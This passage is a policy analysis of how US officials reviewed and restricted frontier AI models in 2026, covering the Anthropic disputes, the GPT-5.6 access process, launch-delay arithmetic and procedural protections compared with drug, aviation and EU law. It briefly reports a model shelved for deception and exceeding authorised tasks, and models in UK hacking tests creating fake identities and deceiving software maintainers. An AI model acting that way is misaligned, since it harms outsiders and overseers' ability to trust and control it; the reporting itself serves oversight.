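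On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that § 4713 requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). If so, Anthropic got no more warning under § 4713 than under the other law, even though § 4713 has better protections on paper. The case was still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

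### How to recognise singling out

A government singles out a company if it treats that company worse than it would have treated a rival whose product posed the same risk. Nobody can observe what officials would have done to the rival, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. Four questions are useful:

- Did the government treat similar models alike?
- Did officials have their evidence before they decided?
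- Did the people who assessed the risk have some other quarrel or business with the company?
- Would fixing the stated problem have been enough, or did the punishment go further?

In the Pentagon dispute, nearly all the evidence suggests that the government singled out Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract and said that it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein caution that the published wording of OpenAI's contract may in practice allow any lawful use, so the two companies' terms may have been less alike than they seemed.

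The only risk analysis was Michael's four-page memo, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Pentagon rules assign that analysis to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. If the Pentagon's problem was the contract terms, it could have stopped buying Claude, as Amodei had offered to help it do, without banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

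### Was the June order aimed at Anthropic?

The June order is a much closer case. Other models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale, which looks unequal, but officials who feared that the bypass exposed Mythos 5's abilities had a reason to treat Fable 5 more strictly. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests a policy that went beyond one company. That evidence is weaker because the request came after officials had been accused of bias, when they had a reason to look even-handed. The treatment also differed, since Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

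Officials had Amazon's findings before they acted, unlike Hegseth in February. But they had threatened Anthropic with export controls some weeks earlier, and the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak was probably not their only reason. The earlier threat was over a customer with suspected Chinese ties, which is also a security concern, so it is weak evidence of a political motive.

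Several of those involved already had a dispute with Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took part in the June calls with Amodei, had announced in March that his department was dropping Anthropic's products on Trump's instructions. The Commerce Department was a defendant in Anthropic's California lawsuit when Lutnick signed the order. The NSA, which reviewed Amazon's findings, belongs to the Defense Department. These connections are less damning because Trump gave his instruction to every agency, which left few senior officials with no connection to the dispute. The NSA had also started using Mythos by about April, so it had a practical interest in good relations with Anthropic.

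The best evidence against a vendetta is that Lutnick lifted the controls within weeks, once Anthropic had patched the flaw. By contrast, Hegseth's measures had no end date, and the government was still defending them in court in September. A government that mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have rejected the patch or kept changing its demands. The US government did get commitments from Anthropic that went beyond the patch, though most concerned security.

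The lack of an explanation in June is only weak evidence that officials were targeting Anthropic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials who were targeting the company would have withheld their reasons 90% of the time, and officials with a sincere security concern 80% of the time, because they often work with secrets. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise their estimate of targeting only from 50% to about 53%. This administration also refused to publish its August review framework, so it can be secretive even when it has no quarrel with a company.

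The earlier dispute matters more because it shows that senior members of the same administration had been willing to punish Anthropic far beyond what their stated concern required. The most likely explanation for the June order is that officials had a real security concern and responded more harshly because they already distrusted the company. Showing that they used the jailbreak as a pretext would require better evidence, such as a draft of Lutnick's letter that predates Amazon's report, or proof that they knew of the same weakness in a rival's model and ignored it.

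### Who supervises the testers

A trusted tester could settle some of these suspicions by running the same tests on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so that outsiders could compare the results with how the government treated each model. This is roughly the job of CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News. The two spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff.

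An evaluator can be independent while still working for the government. It needs to choose its tests without knowing which result its superiors want, and to record its findings before anyone who will act on them can change them. Its staff should not have to fear losing their jobs or budget over an unwelcome result. They should also have no other business with the company whose model they are testing, a condition that Michael's risk memo did not meet.

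CAISSI was never very independent by this standard, since it already belonged to a department run by a political appointee. Yet according to Anthropic, its researchers praised Fable 5's safeguards in June despite their own secretary's order. An evaluator should be free to voice that sort of disagreement.

Resisting political pressure may be harder for the centre under the White House. Its senior staff are due to report to two officials, one of whom, Sean Cairncross, took part in the meeting about Fable 5 on the morning of the order. He could therefore supervise people whose tests might show that a decision he helped make was wrong. An informal arrangement makes this worse because there may be no record of what he asked them to do.

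Pressure could also favour the companies. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A developer on good terms with the president might get a lenient report, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

The administration's main reply is that the change will improve coordination. According to Reuters, a White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic had to deal with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several White House officials in a single afternoon in June. Some people outside the government also think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which would help it. But the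 testers could send their results to the White House promptly without taking instructions from it.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers. Neither addresses whether officials can change a test result.

Publishing the results would make interference easier to detect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes its crash-test data, so a carmaker that suspects favouritism can compare its scores with a rival's. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its evaluations.

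## How government review changes release dates and access

Even a fair and independent tester takes time, and a developer loses sales if a finished model is held back until the results arrive. But the delay can be shorter than the review, because a developer usually has other work to do before a launch.

### When a review delays a launch

After training a model, a developer still has to tune the safeguards, write documentation, set prices and find enough computers to serve customers. A review holds up the launch only if it outlasts the work that can go on at the same time:

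*added delay = review time − preparation time that can run alongside it, and never less than zero*

In a hypothetical case, if a government review takes 30 days and the developer has 20 days of other launch work to do during that time, the review delays the launch by 10 days. If the developer has 40 days of work left, the review does not delay the launch.

Suppose the officials find a weakness on day 30. The developer changes a safeguard, and the officials take 7 days to test it again. The developer has no other work left to do before launch, so all 7 days add to the delay. If a second government needs 14 days and starts only when the first has finished, the launch is delayed by another 14 days.

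| Case | Review time | Work alongside | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has plenty left to do | 30 days | 40 days | None |
| It has less left to do | 30 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| Officials also retest a changed safeguard | 37 days | 20 days | 17 days |
| A second government then starts its own review | 51 days | 20 days | 31 days |
| Both governments start on the same day | 37 days | 20 days | 17 days |

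The retest isn't entirely the government's doing, since a careful developer that found the same weakness itself would also have repaired and retested it.

Waiting in a queue also adds to review time. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). An office that could test only one model at a time, for 30 days each, would have started testing the third model 60 days after the first, even if none of them had a fault. The rule for missed deadlines determines whether the developer must wait that long.

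### Testing a nearly finished model

Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) also reports that officials asked in August for nearly finished models. Testing these is better than testing early versions, because a developer may retrain an early version or loosen a classifier after officials have examined it.

Submitting a nearly finished model also makes delay more likely, because the developer has little work left to do during the review. A 30-day review adds no delay if the developer submits an early version with 45 days of work left, but it adds 25 days if only 5 days of work are left.

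Splitting the review would avoid most of this. Officials could spend 30 days measuring what the early version can do, then 7 days attacking the final safeguards while the developer finishes its last 5 days of work. The launch would slip by 2 days. The split works well if the developer only adjusts safeguards between the two stages. If it is still training the model to write better code, the first results would go out of date.

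The framework's reported limits on employees' access could lengthen the delay if, as Nolan suggests, they apply to the developer's own staff. Suppose 12 of the 20 days of parallel work require engineers to run the model. The developer could then do only the other 8 days of work during the review, and the delay would rise from 10 days to 22.

Staff would also lose the model as a tool for their other work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that while the company was testing GPT-5.6 internally, its researchers' average daily use of the model was more than twice the peak for GPT-5.5. Locking them out for a month could also slow development of the next model, and the launch date of the model under review would not reflect that delay.

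### The GPT-5.6 launch

The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had been discussing the launch with the administration since before the Fable 5 outage, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted the company's next model to go to a short list of trusted partners first. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer". According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

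A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI's own figures support that for one skill. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack, Sol scored 73.5%, Mythos Preview 74.2% and Mythos 5 78%. Sol did less well against real browsers. It found bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the code underneath Chrome, and produced some parts of an attack, but it did not build a complete one on its own.

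The limited preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government". This is milder than Altman's description, since a company can share a list without waiting for an answer. Altman's memo is probably more accurate, because the Associated Press report, O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), describes the customers as approved by the administration.

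In the same announcement, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI accepted the process because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks, and because it hoped to help design a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI executives told reporters that day that the voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

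The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). Sol's abilities in biology, general coding and hacking all drew attention, although the June executive order provided only for a hacking benchmark. Altman said the senior officials who took part included Howard Lutnick, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, all of whom had also dealt with Fable 5. He called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

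OpenAI had permission for a wide release by 8 July (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*). All three models went on general sale the next day. Stan (2026) called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model to clear a government access process (*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*).

The preview lasted 13 days, but the request may have delayed the full launch by less than that. OpenAI did not say when it would otherwise have released the model to everyone. It was still paying outside experts to attack the safeguards during the preview, and it said its own uncertainty about the model was one reason for a phased release. For example, if OpenAI would have spent 8 of the 13 days on that work anyway, the request delayed the launch by 5 days.

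Delaying Luna made little sense as a precaution against hacking. It scored below GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, on three of the four hacking tests in OpenAI's July announcement. Officials may have asked OpenAI to hold back the whole family, or OpenAI may have wanted to launch all three models together.

### Who gets a model first

The government was also deciding which customers would have to wait for GPT-5.6. If two firms sell the same security service and only one is among the 20 approved customers, that firm gets a 13-day head start. Delaying the model for everyone by 13 days would give neither firm an advantage. The developer may prefer selective access because it can sell to some customers during the delay, but the excluded firm may be worse off than under a general delay.

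Limits on which customers can use a model can also continue after testing ends. When GPT-5.6 went on sale, Mythos 5 was still available only to a small set of American organisations. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that new partners in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval.

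A White House official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, or with the 28 messages clearing trusted partners that the government later listed in court, though it may be legally correct, since OpenAI had received only a request. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, objected that no law or process governed the choices: "Just appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out."

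Developers also restrict access themselves. OpenAI reserves Sol's most sensitive hacking abilities for people and organisations in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It has published the application requirements, which include verifying one's identity and, from September, signing in with a physical security key. A firm that OpenAI turns away can also try Anthropic. Officials, by contrast, have published no criteria for their list, and they may also be approving Anthropic's customers, so a firm they leave off may not be able to go there instead.

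Quartz also reports that Altman confirmed continuing talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that the talks affected the review of GPT-5.6. Still, a government that owned part of one developer would profit if that developer's models came out quickly and its rivals' models came out slowly.

### American testers first

In September the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

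A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners. He added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But British testers had also examined Fable 5 before its launch, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or nobody had applied it strictly.

Anthropic seems to have complied. It offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to add foreign partners as quickly as possible. The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his testers did not have the model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Kelly counts it as the second model in a month that the company had not submitted to the institute. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is less clear what it did with GPT-6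 Sol and Luna.

In the invented example above, making the second government wait added 14 days to the delay. In September the developers avoided such a delay by launching without the British test. If the second test is optional, a rule about who goes first can therefore reduce testing without changing the launch date. The institute could still examine the public versions of Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models after launch, but by then attackers could use them too.

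On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported on 12 October that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had since said the institute would keep its access to models before release.

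By December there was evidence that he was right about at least one model. The institute published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), though American testers may have examined the model first. The British institute still depends on the companies' goodwill, because no British law requires them to hand over a model.

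### A launch that OpenAI called off itself

While the White House was arguing over British access, OpenAI shelved a model that no government had asked it to hold back. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

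OpenAI still released a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026). The next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. Customers therefore waited between two and six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. The delay was at least as long as the whole GPT-5.6 preview.

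The formula for delay assumes that the model eventually passes, so it does not apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed. Doing more work in parallel would not have kept the launch on schedule.

A government review focused on hacking might well have approved the model, since a model can be deceptive without being unusually good at hacking. OpenAI's tests found a problem outside the government review's main focus, which is a good reason not to treat government approval as a substitute for company testing. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could have overruled the result. A company in worse financial shape, or a week behind a rival, might have released the same model with a warning.

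### What the waiting costs

Nobody has published a figure for the sales OpenAI lost during the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview. Multiplying daily revenue by 13 would be a bad estimate, because many customers were already paying for GPT-5.5 and would have kept paying. A large company that signed a year's contract with a rival during the preview, however, would cost OpenAI far more than 13 days of income from that customer.

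Anthropic had a chance to win customers after it restored Fable 5 on 1 July, because for eight days its best consumer model was on general sale while Sol was not. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) predicted that Sol's wide release would sharpen competition between the two. There is no record of how many customers switched, and Anthropic had just lost 18 days of Fable 5 sales to a much harsher government measure, so it is difficult to say which company gained overall.

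The claim that restricted access harmed defenders is also mostly unsupported. OpenAI argued in June that it kept the model from people who protect computer systems, and this must be true of some of them. But some of the 20 approved customers may have been defenders, since a sensible official would approve them first. Those who lost out were probably smaller security teams unknown to officials in Washington.

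Some of the harm to defenders may outlast the delay. OpenAI reports that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of its earlier models, and admits that they interfere with some harmless work. It warns that overblocking "creates a security risk of its own" because attackers can switch to other models while defenders wait. OpenAI presents the strict settings as its own cautious choice. If officials pushed for them, though, the review placed a burden on every user that continued after 9 July.

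People who follow the industry disagree about whether open models benefit from being exempt from the August framework. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe a surge of interest in these cheaper models. Nolan reports two opposing arguments, neither supported by data. One is that the exemption helps companies trying to catch up because they face fewer obstacles. The other is that it hurts them because customers may prefer a closed model that looks government-approved.

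Government review would probably reduce closed models' lead over open ones only slightly. Suppose the best closed models are 180 days ahead of the best open ones, and a review delays every closed model by 13 days. The lead falls to 167 days and stays there, because each later model is also only 13 days late. The lead would keep shrinking only if each delay also slowed the training of the next model, for example by preventing researchers from using the current one.

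### What the waiting buys

The main benefit of review should be that testers find faults and developers fix them. Altman said reviewers raised concerns about GPT-5.6, but neither OpenAI nor the government has published those concerns or said what changed as a result. OpenAI says outside experts and trusted partners helped it strengthen the safeguards during the preview.

On 26 June OpenAI said it had spent over 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on an older Nvidia chip, on automated attempts to break the safeguards. On 9 July it gave the total as approximately 700,000. Nearly all the automated testing was therefore probably finished before the preview began, and the extra 13 days probably went mainly on human testing and feedback from partners. Automated testing is also easier to speed up, since 700,000 hours of it would take about three days if spread over 10,000 such chips.

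Better evidence that government testing finds faults comes from Britain. In July the UK institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by models during its hacking evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nolan. The models targeted real people and organisations, creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and trying to trick the volunteers who maintain real software. The testers had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so ordinary users would have been less likely to see this. The count measures a real fault, but the institute responded by fixing its own test setup, adding new network controls and live monitoring. The incidents also show that a government review can itself harm outsiders.

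The other hoped-for benefit is time to patch software before attackers get the model. A delay does little for this unless defenders get the model before the public does. This head start depends on the selection of customers that critics dislike. Measuring the benefit would require a count of the flaws that approved customers found and fixed before the wide release. OpenAI has not published such a count for GPT-5.6.

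Thirteen days was probably too short to help much. If a fix typically takes 30 days to reach most users, no flaw that partners found during the preview would have been fixed on most machines by 9 July. Anthropic's own staged release gave defenders nine weeks between the start of Project Glasswing and the general sale of a model of the same class.

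## Procedural protections companies can seek

A developer that accepts government review can still bargain over how long officials take, what they tell the company and who can overrule them. A testing agreement can set a timetable and protect trade secrets, but a right to sue the government usually requires an act of Congress.

### Eight protections and what they cost

Published criteria let a developer know before launch what could get its model restricted, which it might otherwise learn only from the order that stops the launch. After the June order, Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat, how to remove it and whether other models might face similar restrictions. But fixed criteria go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on managing frontier AI risks, so a list officials write this year will probably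 miss some of next year's dangers. Revising the list every six months would help, though developers would lose some predictability.

Notice gives a company a chance to respond before officials act. The company can then point out simple mistakes, such as an order about a flaw it has already fixed. But this takes time, and the developer of an open-weight model could publish the weights before a ban arrived. Officials would need the power to freeze the release while the company replies.

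A decision deadline prevents officials from blocking a model by never answering. But it may make testers hurry and miss something, and the law must still specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

Companies can ask for an independent decision-maker, so that the official who raised the concern does not also judge whether it was justified. In June, Howard Lutnick imposed the restriction, decided whether Anthropic had done enough, and chose when to lift it. A separate board or judge would need several days to learn the case and would also need its own technical experts, who are scarce.

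If the law requires equal standards for equal capabilities, officials can't recall one company's model and leave a rival's equally dangerous one on sale. They would have to test rival models too, which would slow them down. "Equal" is also hard to define, because two models with the same hacking score may have very different safeguards. And officials who can't restrict one model alone might restrict several when restricting one would have been enough.

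Confidentiality protects a developer's weights, methods and launch plans. It also improves testing, because a developer that expects leaks will show testers as little as it can. Anthropic would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential information but would let them publish their concerns. Developers could remove trade secrets from public reports if they noted what kind of information they had removed, and the evaluator would say whether the cuts were appropriate. Outsiders would still have to trust part of the assessment without being able to check it.

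Companies can ask for a defined way to restore access, so that a restriction doesn't outlast the danger. American rail law is a good example. Under *49 USC 20104*, the transportation secretary's emergency safety orders must describe the hazard and "prescribe standards and procedures for obtaining relief". However, a company may fix only the fault named in the order and leave a related one in place.

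Quick court review limits the damage from a mistaken government order. A lawsuit that takes two years is nearly useless to a developer whose model will be out of date in six months. But a judge who has to rule within days may have incomplete evidence and little knowledge of AI, and the officials who understand the danger best will spend those days preparing for court.

Court review is probably the most valuable of the eight protections, because without it a company has to rely on officials' goodwill for the rest. Executive Order 14409, for example, promises confidentiality and a 30-day limit but gives developers no right to enforce either.

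### Anthropic's safeguards against overreach

Anthropic's June framework offers legislators three safeguards to combine with whatever powers they give the agency:

1. **Court enforcement.** The agency could not fine a developer or ban a model itself. It would have to sue and ask a court to do so. For imminent catastrophic risks, the law could fast-track the lawsuit or allow a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
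2. **Limited grounds.** The agency could act only on the four violations that the framework lists, and not on its own assessment of risk.
3. **Consistent treatment and review.** The agency would hold models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards. It could not favour or penalise a developer for reasons unrelated to the model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. A developer could challenge a remedy through an expedited court process.

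The first safeguard changes who bears the burden of court delays. Under the June order, Anthropic's models were offline while the company decided whether to sue. If the agency had to sue first, the models would stay on sale until it won, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime. A provisional order shifts the burden back to the developer for a limited time.

Anthropic does not say how long the set period should be. Three days would hardly be enough to repeat a test, while ninety days would be close to a permanent ban because the industry replaces its models so quickly.

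The third safeguard also has a gap, because it binds only the agency that enforces the new law. The Pentagon could still label a developer a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department could still send it an export letter, as happened to Anthropic in 2026. To close the gap, Congress would have to limit those powers too, or require officials to use the new law when their concern is a model's safety.

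### When the evaluator misses a danger

The limit on grounds for action is the most debatable of Anthropic's safeguards. Suppose a well-qualified, independent evaluator with plenty of time and access clears Heron, the invented model from earlier, and a week later the agency's own staff discover that Heron can take over a water company's control systems.

None of the four violations applies, because the developer has published its reports, the evaluator was suitable and had what it needed, and neither found a significant risk. So the agency can't ask a court to act, even though it knows about the danger.

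The events of June 2026 were partly a case of this kind. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and the warning about a bypass came from Amazon. Anthropic's safeguard would probably have prevented officials from acting on 12 June, even if the bypass had been as serious as they feared.

The agency could send its evidence to the evaluator and the developer. If either agreed that the risk was significant, that finding would count as a violation. An honest evaluator would probably reconsider, but Anthropic's proposal doesn't require evaluators to do so or set a deadline. The agency could also argue that an evaluator who missed something so serious must have had too little time. If courts accepted that argument, the agency could use it whenever it disagreed with an evaluator, and the limit would constrain the agency very little.

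Still, there is good reason to distrust an agency's second opinion. In a hypothetical case, evaluators clear 1,000 models, five of which are dangerous. The agency rechecks them all and flags four of the five, but it also wrongly flags about 5% of the safe models, or about 50. Only four of the 54 flagged models, about 7%, are dangerous. If the agency could ban models on its own judgement, it would mostly ban safe ones.

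A second evaluation would remove most of the false alarms. If a new evaluator examined the 54 flagged models, confirmed three of the four real dangers and repeated 5% of the false alarms (two or three models), about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The result would be worse if the second evaluator used the same methods as the first, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

Congress could therefore add a fifth ground for action. If the agency had specific evidence of a danger that the evaluator had missed, it could order a second evaluation, by an evaluator the agency had not chosen, and ask a court to delay the model's release until the results arrived. This would cost the developer of a safe model perhaps two weeks of sales. That seems justified for models that might cause a catastrophe, as long as the agency can't keep ordering evaluations until it gets the answer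 it wants.

### Drugs, aircraft and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives the agency 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review and sets a 180-day review cycle. In practice, the FDA aims to meet separate goals that it negotiates with industry, which allow about ten months for a standard review. If the FDA misses the goal date, the drug still can't be sold until the agency approves it.

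The FDA's process for refusing applications is more useful to AI policy than its timetable. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends a complete response letter that describes every specific deficiency it found and, where possible, recommends fixes. The company can correct the faults and apply again, which starts a new cycle of two or six months, or ask for a hearing. Before any letter, reviewers must try to report simple problems promptly and offer a meeting at around day 90. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), a technology vendor, the FDA now also publishes these letters and was still revising its disclosure policy in September. A similar letter for an AI model would need a confidential annex, because attackers might use a description of the fault to exploit it.

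Aviation law is closer to what happened in June, because it deals with products already in use. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke a certificate immediately, without giving the holder a chance to answer first. The FAA must still tell the holder its reasons before acting, under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020). The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the full appeal within 60 days, after which the holder can go to court.

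Congress added the five-day review in 2000. Pilot and airline groups had supported it as a way to provide due process "where now none exists", as quoted in AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*. But under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, the judge assumes that the FAA's factual claims are true and considers only whether suspending the order would probably endanger safety. That would have been little help to Anthropic, which disputed the facts. It would have had a better chance in the 60-day appeal, where the board is not bound by the FAA's findings.

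In the European Union, a developer can release a model without permission, and the European Commission can act if it finds a problem. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can demand documents but must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline. Under *Article 92*, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models.

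*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on recalls has no such condition, so a recall request only has to meet the general condition that it be "necessary and appropriate". A court might well expect at least as much evidence for a recall, but the article does not explicitly require it.

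Developers have clearer rights over procedure. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives them the protections of an older product safety law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Authorities must state the exact grounds for a decision and explain how to challenge it. They must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they decide. In urgent cases they can decide first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

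On 20 July 2026, the European Commission added detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if a developer appears to have broken the act and there is a risk of serious damage. This gives the EU something close to a veto over a new release. The regulation sets no end date for interim measures and does not require a court to confirm them.

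The same regulation handles secret evidence well in cases that may lead to a fine. The developer's staff see a redacted file, while the outside lawyers and technical experts it hires can normally see the whole file if they promise not to share it. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its answer can be no longer than 50 pages.

So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Euronews then reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the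 EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers these incidents because they happened during testing. In late November, the Commission was still questioning both companies and had not announced any restriction or recall (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Nobody yet knows how well the procedural rights would work against a real order.

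| | US drug approval | US aviation emergency order | EU AI Act | June 2026 export order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product's status before a decision** | Off the market | In use | On sale, unless the Commission orders interim measures | On sale |
| **Reasons** | Every deficiency identified | Charges or other reasons, before the order | Exact grounds | A legal finding without facts |
| **Chance to respond** | Meetings, and a hearing on request | On appeal, after the order | At least 10 working days, or afterwards if urgent | Informal calls only |
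| **Time limit** | 180-day cycle, then 2 or 6 months for a new attempt | 5 days on the emergency, 60 on the appeal | None stated for interim measures | None |
| **Outside review** | Courts | NTSB, then courts | EU courts | Very limited |
| **Way back** | Fix the faults and apply again | Win the appeal or satisfy the FAA | Satisfy the Commission, for example through binding commitments | Satisfy the Commerce Secretary |

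None of the systems compared here is right for AI on its own. The drug system gives the best explanations but is far too slow. Aviation has the best emergency timetable, but its five-day review would need to let the judge look at test results.

### What US export law withholds

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on how US federal agencies make decisions. It normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments, and it lets people ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts export controls from nearly all of the Act, including the parts on rule-making, hearings and court review.

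The exemption has two exceptions, both concerning penalties for violations. A company that the Commerce Department accuses of breaking an export order can get a formal hearing before the department fines it, but a company that obeys the order has no such right. So Anthropic would have had a better claim to a hearing if it had kept serving foreigners, though it would also have risked criminal prosecution.

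The National Academies noted that the 1979 export law was the only major export control statute to exempt the department's actions from court review under the act. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that the exemption was unnecessary and recommended repealing it, but Congress kept it when it rewrote the law in 2018.

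The recommendation still looks sound. The Administrative Procedure Act already lets agencies skip public comment on foreign affairs matters and in emergencies, so officials could act quickly without a special exemption. The exemption would mainly shield their decisions from judicial review. Courts are badly placed to assess foreign military threats, as officials would point out, but they already defer heavily to the government on such questions.

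A company in Anthropic's position still has a few options:

- It can appeal within the Commerce Department, to the under secretary who runs the export control office. In June that was Jeffrey Kessler, who would have had to overrule his own boss.
- It can argue in court that officials acted outside the powers Congress gave them. Judges demand a very clear violation. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made this kind of argument against an export restriction and lost its appeal in 2022.
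- It can bring a constitutional claim, such as a lack of due process or punishment for its speech.

The second option would have been difficult for Anthropic. It had a strong argument that using a chatbot is not an export, but a judge might have found the law too unclear for that argument to succeed. A constitutional claim could have done better, although Anthropic might have had trouble seeing the evidence, because BIS's *Judicial review of agency action* (2020) allows the department to show classified evidence to the judge alone. The rule does not itself give anyone a right to court review.

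### The argument from *Freedman v. Maryland*

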